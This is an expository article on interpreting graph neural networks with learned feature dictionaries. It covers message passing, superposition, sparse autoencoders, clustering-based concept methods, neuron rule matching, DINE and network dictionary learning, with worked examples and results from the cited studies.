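# Interpreting Graph Neural Networks with Learned Feature Dictionaries

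## Graph neural networks, superposition and sparse dictionaries

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, with edges that link pairs of them. It can represent a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, or the atmosphere, with points around the globe as nodes and edges linking each point to others. Nodes and edges usually have input data called attributes, such as an atom's element, a bond's length or the air pressure at a point. A GNN uses these attributes and the links between nodes to predict properties of individual nodes, edges or the whole graph, such as whether a molecule will dissolve in water.

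A trained GNN computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody chose. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what such numbers represent in neural networks. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. SAEs became prominent through work on language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found, among many other patterns, one that is active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. A comparable pattern in a GNN would represent something like a ring of atoms or a tropical cyclone.

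### Message passing and pooling

Most GNNs compute by message passing. Each node $v$ holds a vector $h_v$, its embedding, which starts out as the node's attributes. In one round every node gathers its neighbours' vectors, combines them and transforms the result. The general form comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*:

$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{vu}), \qquad h_v' = U(h_v, m_v)$$

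Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $e_{vu}$ holds the attributes of the edge between $v$ and $u$. All nodes share the same learned message function $M$ and update function $U$. Because the messages are summed, the order of the neighbours doesn't affect the result.

In a small example, three carbon atoms A, B and C form a triangle, and an oxygen atom D is attached to C. (This is cyclopropanol without its hydrogens.) Each carbon has the attributes (1, 0) and the oxygen has (0, 1). Each message is the neighbour's vector. The update adds the node's own vector to the sum of its messages to get $(x, y)$, then outputs $(x - 2y,\ y)$ with any negative number set to zero.

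| Node | Start | Sum of neighbours | With own vector added | New embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| C | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| D | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

C began with the same vector as A and B, but now differs from them because it has an oxygen next to it. After a second round of the same rule, A becomes (5, 1). Its second number is no longer zero because there is an oxygen two steps away. In general, after $k$ rounds a node's embedding depends on everything within $k$ steps of it and nothing farther away.

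To predict something about the whole molecule, the network has to merge the four embeddings into one, a step called pooling. After the first round, a sum gives (7, 2), a mean gives (1.75, 0.5), and a maximum taken in each position gives (3, 1). Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that a sum can preserve the full collection of node vectors, including repeats, provided that the network encodes them suitably first. A mean preserves only the proportions, and a maximum preserves only which values occur. For example, two separate copies of the molecule would double the sum but leave the mean and the maximum unchanged.

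Three designs recur throughout the literature, and they differ mainly in how a node combines its neighbours.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, treats each node as its own neighbour and scales every incoming vector by the number of links at both ends:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\Big)$$

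where $d_v$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours plus one, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ a simple nonlinear function. In the molecule above, D's vector reaches C with weight $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 4} \approx 0.35$ and A's with $1/\sqrt{3 \cdot 4} \approx 0.29$. The effect is a kind of smoothing, which tends to make nearby nodes alike.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues designed, keeps the plain sum:

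$$h_v' = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1 + \epsilon)\, h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that sets how much weight the node's own vector gets. The worked example was a GIN step with $\epsilon = 0$ and a single layer in place of the MLP. Because a plain sum reflects how many neighbours of each kind there are, GIN can tell apart any two graphs that this kind of message passing can, though there are pairs of different graphs that no such network can tell apart.

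The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much each neighbour should count. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version in which a small learned function scores each pair of linked nodes from their two vectors. A softmax then turns a node's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the new embedding is the weighted sum, passed through a nonlinear function. Two neighbours of the same node can therefore have very different influence, whereas in a GCN a neighbour's influence depends only on link counts.

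### What explainers leave open

The standard way to explain a GNN's prediction is to look for the part of the input behind it. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, take a trained network and one of its predictions $Y$ and search for a small subgraph $G_S$, with attributes $X_S$, that maximises

$$H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\ X = X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the network is trained, so the task is to find the subgraph that makes the network's prediction least uncertain. There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, scales each edge by its number, and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent with a penalty on their total size. It then removes the edges with low numbers. It uses a similar set of numbers to select the attributes that matter.

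On synthetic graphs with planted motifs (small recurring subgraphs), Ying and colleagues' method recovered the motif more accurately than rival methods, by up to 43%. On real molecules, it picked out rings and NO₂ groups.

Suppose GNNExplainer highlights an NO₂ group. The network might have a feature devoted to NO₂ groups, detect nitrogen and oxygen separately and combine the evidence, or respond to a broad class of chemical groups that includes NO₂. Any of these could produce the same highlighted atoms. GNNExplainer can also merge its explanations for a whole class into one prototype, which is more general but is still a piece of graph. The attention weights in a GAT are part of the network itself, but Ying and colleagues object to using them as explanations because a layer has one set of weights for its edges, while an edge may be essential for the prediction at one node and irrelevant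 at another.

Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) note in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* that most work on interpreting GNNs shows which nodes or edges mattered, but not which features the network formed or how it arranges them. A feature here is a direction in activation space meant to represent one pattern in the input. How far an embedding extends along that direction indicates how strongly the pattern is present.

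### Superposition

A single neuron (one position in the activation vector) usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions.

Two dimensions are enough to see it. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours. Put red, green and blue at equal angles in a plane:

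$$\text{red} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A mixed colour is the sum of the three vectors, each multiplied by the amount of its colour. Each coordinate depends on more than one colour. The first goes up with red and down with green and blue, and the second depends on the difference between green and blue.

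The drawback is that different colours can land on the same point. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, sits at (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because the green and blue cancel most of the red. If at most two of red, green and blue may be present at once, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one mixture. This rule excludes salmon and also white, but it rarely excludes an input if the data are sparse, meaning that few features are present in any one input.

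Reading the colours back is less straightforward than storing them. The obvious method is to take the dot product of the point with each colour's direction. For purple, which is full red plus full blue, this gives 1/2 for red, −1 for green and 1/2 for blue. Setting negatives to zero leaves the right two colours, but at half their true strength, because directions that are not at right angles interfere with each other.

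In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two opposed pairs. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have much more room because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse an idealised model in which each feature is either on or off. With $n$ suitably spread directions in $d$ dimensions, a simple readout can, with high probability, identify a random set of up to roughly $d/\log n$ active features. If the readout has to work for every possible combination, their guarantee for the most evenly spaced directions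 falls to about $\sqrt{d}$ active features.

We might expect superposition in GNNs because a node's embedding has a fixed width, and each round of message passing mixes in more information from the surrounding graph. Pertl and colleagues found strong overlap between features in small GNNs, even in networks with spare dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Undoing superposition means finding the directions without knowing them in advance. An ordinary autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it on the other side. A sparse autoencoder has a *wide* middle layer and allows only a few of its units to be active at a time. For an embedding $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ features, usually with $n$ larger than $d$, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as

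$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The encoder, on the left, turns the embedding into $n$ feature activations $z$. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Those columns are the feature directions, and together they make up the dictionary. The vectors $b$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

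$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

For example, suppose a dictionary has three features in two dimensions, with unit-length columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same vectors as its rows, and all offsets are zero. For the embedding (3, 4), the activations are 3, 4 and $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. If all three stayed on, the decoder would return (6, 8), twice the input. If only the largest stays on, the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which matches the input exactly. For the embedding (3, 4.5), the largest activation is 5.4, so the decoder returns (3.24, 4.32), with a squared error of 0.09.

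In the same example, two sparse descriptions rebuild (3, 4) perfectly: 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third alone. Their L1 penalties are $7\lambda$ and $5\lambda$, so training favours the description with one feature.

If every column were ten times longer and every activation ten times smaller, the rebuilt embedding would stay the same but the penalty would fall to a tenth of its value. Fixing each column's length at one (the "unit norm") prevents this. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

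As a side effect, the penalty makes every activation too small, whatever the column length. If a single feature with true strength $a$ explains the input, training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the 5 in the example would shrink to 4.5.

TopK avoids the shrinkage by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and zeroes the others, as the example did with $k = 1$, and training minimises only the reconstruction loss. Gao and colleagues found that on language-model activations this also gave better reconstructions for the same number of active features. However, every input gets the same $k$, no matter how simple or complicated it is. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore rank activations across a whole batch. For 100 inputs and $k = 32$, BatchTopK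 keeps the 3,200 largest activations, regardless of which inputs they belong to. In one of their language-model SAEs, some inputs ended up with a single active feature and others with more than 80. After training there is no batch to rank against, so BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over a number of batches. BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK on both language models they tried. They did not test whether the features were any easier to understand.

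In a graph example, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies BatchTopK to 256-dimensional molecule embeddings. Its dictionary has 1,024 features, with an average of 64 active per molecule. This is not very sparse by the standards of language models.

Another problem with large dictionaries is dead features, which stop activating during training and then contribute nothing. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, about 2% of features were dead in a dictionary of one million and about 65% in one of 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small extra loss that trains dead features to predict what the live ones fail to reconstruct. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* uses the other common method, periodically resetting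 features that have stopped activating.

Showing that a dictionary's features are meaningful requires evidence beyond good reconstruction. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per input, by giving each possible input its own feature, but such a dictionary would just be a list of the data.

### Nodes, edges or whole graphs

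In a language model, the obvious place to train a dictionary is on the vector for each token of text. A GNN has several possible places, and the choice determines what kinds of features the dictionary can learn.

When a dictionary is trained on node embeddings, all nodes share it and each feature has an activation at every node, so features are easy to locate. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained node-level SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, and could draw each feature as a map of the globe. Training on nodes also provides a lot of data. GraphCast has 40,962 nodes, and forty years of weather gave them 2.39 billion embeddings per layer. However, node-level dictionaries miss anything that no single node's embedding contains. For example, whether a molecule has two rings far apart is a fact about the whole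 graph, and after three rounds of message passing there may be no atom that has received information from both rings. Neighbouring nodes also see much the same surroundings, so there are far fewer independent examples than embeddings.

Edge embeddings exist only if the network maintains them. The basic scheme treats edges as fixed attributes, though Gilmer and colleagues note that a network can give them hidden states. *Neural Message Passing with Edge Updates for Predicting Properties of Molecules* (2018) gives each edge such a state and updates it every round from its old value and the states of the two nodes it joins. A dictionary trained on these states suits patterns that involve a pair, such as a type of bond or contact between two parts of a molecule. A property of a single node can appear only through the edges that touch the node, repeated across all of them.

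Pooled embeddings give one vector per graph. They are the natural choice when the network predicts something about the whole graph, because its final layers take them as input. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* trains its dictionary on these embeddings. Pooling loses location, so a feature can be active for a molecule without any indication of which atoms are responsible. It also leaves less training data, since each molecule supplies one vector instead of one per atom.

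A less obvious loss concerns sparsity. Suppose each node embedding is a sparse sum of feature directions, $h_v = \sum_i z_{v,i}\, w_i$. Sum pooling then gives

$$\sum_v h_v = \sum_i \Big(\sum_v z_{v,i}\Big) w_i$$

The directions stay the same, and each feature's new activation is its total over the nodes. But the pooled vector contains every feature that was active at any node. In a molecule of 30 atoms with four active features each, that could be up to 120 features. As the colours showed, sparsity makes the decomposition unique, so the pooled vector may be much harder to decompose than the node vectors. Mean pooling has the same difficulty, with smaller activations. Maximum pooling is not linear, so the sum above does not apply and a node-level direction may not carry over.

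No level seems right in general. Two studies that train dictionaries on the same GNN at different levels could report quite different features, and both could be correct.

### Probes and their scores

Researchers commonly test whether an embedding encodes a *known* property by fitting a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict the property from the activations. A probe can use the whole embedding, or it can use the activation of one SAE feature to test whether that feature tracks a property such as ring membership.

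Unlike probes, SAEs do not need labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this difference explains much of the disagreement over whether SAEs are useful. In large tests on language models, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations detected known concepts at least as well as classifiers trained on SAE features. This is expected, because a compressed description cannot hold more information than the original. On this view, SAEs are useful when nobody knows beforehand which concepts to look for. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

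AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected).

AUROC and F1 can disagree badly when positives are rare. In MacMillan and Ouellette's weather data, nodes without a tropical cyclone outnumber nodes with one by about 10,000 to one. A feature that fired at every cyclone node and at 1% of the others would have an AUROC of 0.995, but it would make about a hundred false detections for every correct one, and its F1 score would be 0.02. The cut-off also matters. Pertl and colleagues count a concept as present in a network from an AUROC of 0.60, at which a positive example outranks a negative one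 only six times in ten. When researchers test thousands of features and report the best, as Gao and colleagues do for each of 61 concepts in language models, the best feature's score may be partly luck unless they check it again on fresh data.

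## Clusters, neurons and latent motifs: dictionaries before sparse autoencoders

Researchers were looking for reusable patterns in GNNs, usually called concepts, several years before SAEs became popular. Some clustered the embeddings, some examined neurons one at a time, and one group factorised pieces of the graph without using a trained model. Most of these methods amount to a dictionary with an added restriction, which largely determines what the method can find.

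### Graphs with planted motifs

Graphs with deliberately planted concepts are helpful for testing methods that look for concepts. Ying and colleagues built several such graphs for GNNExplainer, and researchers have kept reusing them.

The best known is BA-Shapes. It starts from a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes, a random graph in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. It then attaches 80 five-node "houses" (a square with a triangular roof) and adds 70 random edges. The GNN has to label every node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the base graph. All nodes have the same attributes, so the GNN can only use the links to tell them apart. BA-Community joins two such graphs, and the GNN must also identify which of the two a node belongs to, which makes eight classes. BA-Grid attaches 80 three-by-three grids instead of houses. Tree-Grid attaches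 grids to a binary tree, and Tree-Cycles attaches six-node cycles to one.

Two properties of these graphs affect how to interpret the results. First, the motifs never share nodes, since the 700 nodes of BA-Shapes are 300 base nodes plus 80 houses of five nodes each. Second, the classes are uneven. In BA-Grid, 720 of the 1,020 nodes belong to a grid, so a model that always answers "grid" is right 71% of the time.

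### Clustering node embeddings

Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *GCExplainer*, applied k-means clustering to the node embeddings of a trained GNN, taken from its last round of message passing. The algorithm places $k$ centres $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and assigns each node $v$ to one of them, $a(v)$, so as to make this sum small:

$$\sum_v \lVert h_v - c_{a(v)} \rVert^2$$

Each cluster is treated as one concept. A person interprets it by looking at the five nodes closest to its centre, each drawn with the surrounding part of the graph.

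This is already a dictionary. The centres are the entries, and the reconstruction of an embedding is

$$\hat{h}_v = \sum_i z_{v,i}\, c_i$$

where exactly one $z_{v,i}$ equals 1 and the rest are 0. The sum that k-means minimises is the same reconstruction loss as in an SAE. The restriction is even tighter than in a TopK SAE with one active feature, because the activation cannot vary. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds both (3, 4) and (6, 8), with activations of 5 and 10. With k-means, the two points need a centre each, or else they share one at (4.5, 6) and both reconstructions are wrong.

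Magister and colleagues used concept completeness, a score from earlier work on other kinds of networks, to measure whether the clusters capture enough to predict a node's class. They trained a decision tree to predict the class from the cluster alone, and completeness is the tree's accuracy on test data. The tree's best prediction is the most common class in each cluster. If a cluster holds 60 house tops and 20 house middles, the tree gets at most 60 of the 80 right. On BA-Shapes, completeness was 0.810 with 5 clusters, 0.964 with 10 and 0.956 with 15.

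| Dataset | Accuracy of the GNN | Concept completeness |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Community | 0.990 | 0.678 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 0.869 | 0.713 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.955 | 0.949 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.956 | 0.964 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| Reddit-Binary (discussion threads) | 0.899 | 0.967 |
| BA-Grid | 0.952 | 1.000 |

Completeness can be higher than the GNN's accuracy because the tree learns from the true labels. The tree is a probe that takes the cluster as input instead of the embedding, and it has a probe's usual limits. The low score on BA-Community is more interesting because the GNN was almost perfect there. Magister and colleagues attribute this to the two base graphs, whose 600 nodes make up only two of the eight classes but dominate the clusters. That is plausible, since k-means reduces its total error most by placing centres in large, spread-out groups.

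The clusters picked up finer distinctions than the labels required. A single edge connects each house to the base graph, so one of the house's two bottom nodes is on the near side of that edge and the other is on the far side. Magister and colleagues listed eight such roles in advance, and k-means on the raw embeddings recovered five of them at the best layer. Two other clustering algorithms recovered none, because they grouped nodes from the same house instead of nodes with the same role in different houses.

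A follow-up, *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), moved the clustering inside the network. Its Concept Encoder Module applies a softmax to each node embedding, divides the result by its largest entry, and rounds every entry to 0 or 1 at a cut-off of 0.5. Nodes with the same string of zeros and ones share a concept. For example, the embedding (−1.2, 2.3) becomes roughly (0.03, 1) and then (0, 1), while (2.2, 1.8) becomes roughly (1, 0.67) and then (1, 1). An embedding with $m$ numbers allows up to $2^m$ strings, so users don't have to choose the number of concepts beforehand. The module found some rare concepts that GCExplainer missed, such as a house attached to the base graph by its roof, which happens only through a random edge. Its completeness was up to about 12% higher than GCExplainer's.

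### A node in two motifs

Both methods give every node exactly one concept, which Magister and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. This is a problem when a node belongs to two motifs, which is common in chemistry. In indole, for example, a six-membered ring and a five-membered ring share two carbon atoms, and each of those carbons is fully part of both rings.

Suppose that a network represents membership of a house by the direction (1, 0) and membership of a grid by (0, 1). A node in both has the embedding (1, 1). If k-means has centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the node is equally far from each, so k-means assigns it to one arbitrarily and loses the other membership. Adding a third centre at (1, 1) fixes the reconstruction, but nothing in the clustering connects the new cluster to the other two. Someone counting house nodes would have to inspect the clusters to find that two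 of them contain house nodes.

The number of clusters needed grows quickly when motifs overlap. Ten motifs that may overlap in pairs need 10 clusters for the individual motifs and 45 for the pairs. If any combination can occur, they need 1,023. A dictionary that allows several active entries needs ten entries in every case. Self-organising maps, a relative of k-means that researchers have also applied to a network for crystals, have the same problem.

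In the Concept Encoder Module, the whole string identifies the cluster, so a string like (1, 1) stands for one cluster even though it contains two ones. Magister later found that the individual positions in these codes have no meaning of their own.

The planted-motif benchmarks can't reveal any of this. Their motifs don't overlap and their classes are mutually exclusive, so a method can score perfectly with only one concept per node.

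### Neurons as logical rules

A dictionary made of neurons does allow overlap, because several neurons can be active at the same node. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) took the neurons of trained GNNs as they were and searched for a logical rule that matched each one. The rules combine simple conditions, such as "is a nitrogen", "is next to two oxygens" or "has exactly three neighbours", with *and*, *or* and *not*. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the search keeps the ten best rules of each length and extends only those.

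If $C$ is the set of nodes where a rule holds and $A$ is the set where the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, the score for one graph is

$$\frac{|C \cap A|}{|C \cup A|} \times \frac{\text{activation inside } C}{\text{total activation}}$$

Suppose a rule holds at five atoms and the neuron is active at four, three of which satisfy the rule. The first factor is 3/6. If 80% of the neuron's activation falls on atoms where the rule holds, the score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The search averages this score over all graphs and takes the best threshold.

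On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, Xuanyuan and colleagues found one neuron that responded to NO₂ groups and another that responded to carbon rings. A third responded to atoms that are neither fluorine nor chlorine and have exactly one carbon neighbour. On IMDB-Binary, where the graphs link actors and the task is to tell action films from romances, many neurons perfectly matched a rule about how many neighbours a node has. One was active at nodes with at most seven neighbours and counted towards action, while another was active at nodes with at most five and counted towards romance.

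The "carbon ring" label deserves some caution. The conditions available for MUTAG concern an atom's element, its neighbours and the number of links they have. No combination of them can express that a chain of atoms closes into a ring. MUTAG consists of aromatic nitro compounds, in which most carbons sit in rings, so a rule about carbons and their neighbours can pick out ring atoms without testing for a ring. In other molecules, the same rule might fail to identify rings.

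Individual neurons were imperfect dictionary entries. At least three neurons in the MUTAG network detected roughly the same NO₂ groups, so ablating one was uninformative because the others still detected them. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, the neurons with the most influence on the output typically scored around 0.5, which means the rules described them only partly. Such scores could result from superposition or from a list of conditions that lacks the right one. Longer training also made neurons harder to describe. Two MUTAG networks, trained for 100 and 400 passes through the data, had the same test accuracy but clearly different scores.

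### DINE: dimensions that match communities

If the existing dimensions are hard to read, one can try to learn better ones. *DINE* (Piaggesi, Khosla and colleagues, 2023) did this for node embeddings trained to predict links between nodes. Some of the embeddings came from a GCN and others from DeepWalk, an older method that learns from random walks without message passing.

In such embeddings, a high dot product between two nodes suggests a link. Piaggesi and colleagues therefore measure what dimension $d$ contributes to the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ by leaving it out:

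$$\mu_d(u, v) = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i} u_i v_i \;-\; \frac{1}{D-1} \sum_{i \neq d} u_i v_i$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions. Suppose $D = 3$ and the dimensions' products for some edge are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is 0.4. Without the first dimension it falls to 0.15, so that dimension contributes 0.25. The other two contribute negatively. The explanation of a dimension is the subgraph of all edges to which it contributes positively.

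A dimension counts as interpretable if its subgraph matches one community, a densely linked part of the network. Its score is the highest F1 between the subgraph and any community. If a dimension's subgraph has 1,000 edges and 800 of them belong to a community of 1,600 edges, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. A second score measures sparsity as the logarithm of the subgraph's size divided by the logarithm of the network's size, and lower is better.

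DINE itself is a small autoencoder with one hidden layer of $K$ units, whose values $h_d(v)$ lie between 0 and 1. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v \lVert x_v - \tilde{x}_v \rVert^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$$

The first is the reconstruction loss, with $x_v$ the original embedding and $\tilde{x}_v$ the rebuilt one. The other two replace the sparsity penalty of an SAE. For each dimension and node, let $P_{d,v} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_u h_d(u)\,h_d(v)$, which measures how strongly the node takes part in that dimension's edges. Then

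$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \mathrm{MSE}\!\left(\frac{PP^\top}{\lVert PP^\top \rVert},\ \frac{I}{\lVert I \rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{size}} = \log K + \sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $I$ is the identity matrix and $p_d$ is dimension $d$'s share of the total. The orthogonality loss penalises dimensions that involve the same nodes. One way to avoid overlap would be to put everything into a single dimension, and the size loss prevents this. It is zero when all shares are equal and reaches $\log K$ when one dimension has everything.

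On the citation network CiteSeer, DINE raised the community score of DeepWalk embeddings from 0.43 to 0.64 and that of the GCN embeddings from 0.42 to 0.53. Piaggesi and colleagues also tried SPINE, a sparse autoencoder originally designed for word embeddings, in an early application of SAEs to node embeddings. The two methods were about equally interpretable. For example, SPINE had a higher community score on Flickr (0.70 against 0.66), and DINE had a higher one on CiteSeer (0.64 against 0.54). But SPINE's embeddings were worse at predicting links on all five networks in the main comparison. On Wiki, a network of web pages, its AUROC was 0.82, against 0.91 for DINE and 0.85 for the original embeddings.

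DINE scores a dimension by how well it matches a community, which is a region of one particular network. This makes it almost the opposite of GCExplainer. The 80 houses in BA-Shapes are in 80 separate regions, so a dimension that responded to all of them would match no single community and score poorly. DINE is suited to finding which part of a social network a dimension covers, and was not designed to find motifs that recur across a graph or in many molecules.

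### Latent motifs

Network dictionary learning does look for recurring structure, and it allows overlap as well. *Online matrix factorization for Markovian data and applications to Network Dictionary Learning* (2019) proposed the method, and Lyu, Kureh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning low-rank latent mesoscale structures in networks*, developed it further. They sample a random path of $k$ nodes from a network, usually 21, and record every link between those nodes in a $k \times k$ table of zeros and ones. Each table, written out as one long column, becomes a column of a matrix $X$. They then look for two matrices without negative entries such that

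$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of $W$, reshaped back into a table, is a "latent motif", a small graph whose links have weights between 0 and 1. Each column of $H$ specifies how much of each latent motif goes into one sample.

With paths of three nodes, a sample is either a bare path or a triangle. Two latent motifs cover both cases. The first contains the two links of the path, and the second contains only the link that closes the triangle. A bare path uses only the first, and a triangle uses both.

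A sample of 21 nodes can vary in 190 possible links, but just 25 latent motifs were enough to rebuild Caltech's Facebook network with over 95% accuracy. Accuracy here is the number of links shared by the original and rebuilt networks divided by the number found in either. Lyu and colleagues reached the same level on two protein interaction networks, and over 70% on another Facebook network. However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the motifs are specific to a network, because latent motifs learned from a purely random graph rebuilt the Facebook networks of MIT, Harvard and UCLA with at least 72% accuracy. These networks are so sparse that most samples contain little besides the path itself.

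A more basic limitation for interpretability is that this procedure doesn't involve a trained model. The matrix $X$ contains links, whereas an SAE is trained on activations. Suppose two GNNs are trained on the same network, one to predict friendships and the other to predict what people study. Their embeddings may have little in common, but the latent motifs will be the same for both, and also for a GNN with random weights. A GNN may not use a common latent motif, and it may depend on a rare structure that the factorisation leaves out. Latent motifs can suggest what to look for in a model, but only examining the model can show whether it uses them.

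*MotifExplainer* (Yu and Gao, 2022) extracts motifs from a graph by fixed rules, such as taking every cycle, and then uses the trained GNN to identify which ones matter for a prediction. The GNN affects how the motifs are ranked, but it can't add a motif that the rules don't produce.

### Concepts built into the layers

The most recent work in the GCExplainer line changes message passing itself. In the Concept Graph Convolution (CGC) of Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, each node has an ordinary embedding $u_i$ and a concept vector $q_i$, which comes from the softmax step of the Concept Encoder Module. One layer mixes the two and then gathers the neighbours:

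$$h_i = (1-\eta)\,u_i W + \eta\, q_i W, \qquad w_{ij} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{A}_{ij} + \gamma\,\alpha_{ij}$$

The edge weight $w_{ij}$ combines the GCN's fixed weight $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ with an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ computed from the two nodes' concept vectors. After summing the weighted messages, the layer applies the softmax step again to get new concept vectors. The network learns $\eta$ and $\gamma$, and a penalty pulls both towards 0.8 to encourage the use of concepts. A "pure" version drops the ordinary embeddings.

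Besides the older benchmarks, Magister and Liò used tasks with one label per graph. In Grid, the network detects whether a graph contains a grid. In Grid-House, it determines whether a graph contains one of the two motifs or both. In STARS, it counts star-shaped motifs. For these tasks they redefined completeness so that the decision tree gets the number of nodes with each concept. GCExplainer had predicted a graph's label from the concept of a single node, so its score on Mutagenicity isn't comparable with the one below. Each cell gives accuracy, then completeness, in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

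| Dataset | CGC | Pure CGC | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (houses) | 98.9 / 96.7 | 98.7 / 84.6 | 96.9 / 95.3 |
| BA-Community (houses) | 69.6 / 67.2 | 82.7 / 74.2 | 70.6 / 61.0 |
| BA-Grid | 99.9 / 99.4 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 98.8 / 94.0 |
| Tree-Grid | 99.4 / 93.9 | 99.2 / 96.9 | 86.0 / 84.0 |
| Grid | 99.2 / 99.1 | 97.9 / 97.7 | 87.6 / 91.4 |
| Grid-House | 55.4 / 50.0 | 55.5 / 50.0 | 63.0 / 50.3 |
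| STARS | 98.9 / 98.5 | 98.8 / 98.2 | 97.8 / 97.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4 / 71.7 | 77.7 / 71.5 | 75.6 / 72.5 |

Building in concepts didn't reduce accuracy on most of these tasks. However, the GCN in the comparison also had the softmax step added so that it would produce concepts, and an ordinary GCN might do better. No model learned Grid-House, the only task here with two kinds of motif in the same graph, so we can infer little from it about concepts, including whether the limit of one concept per node caused the failure.

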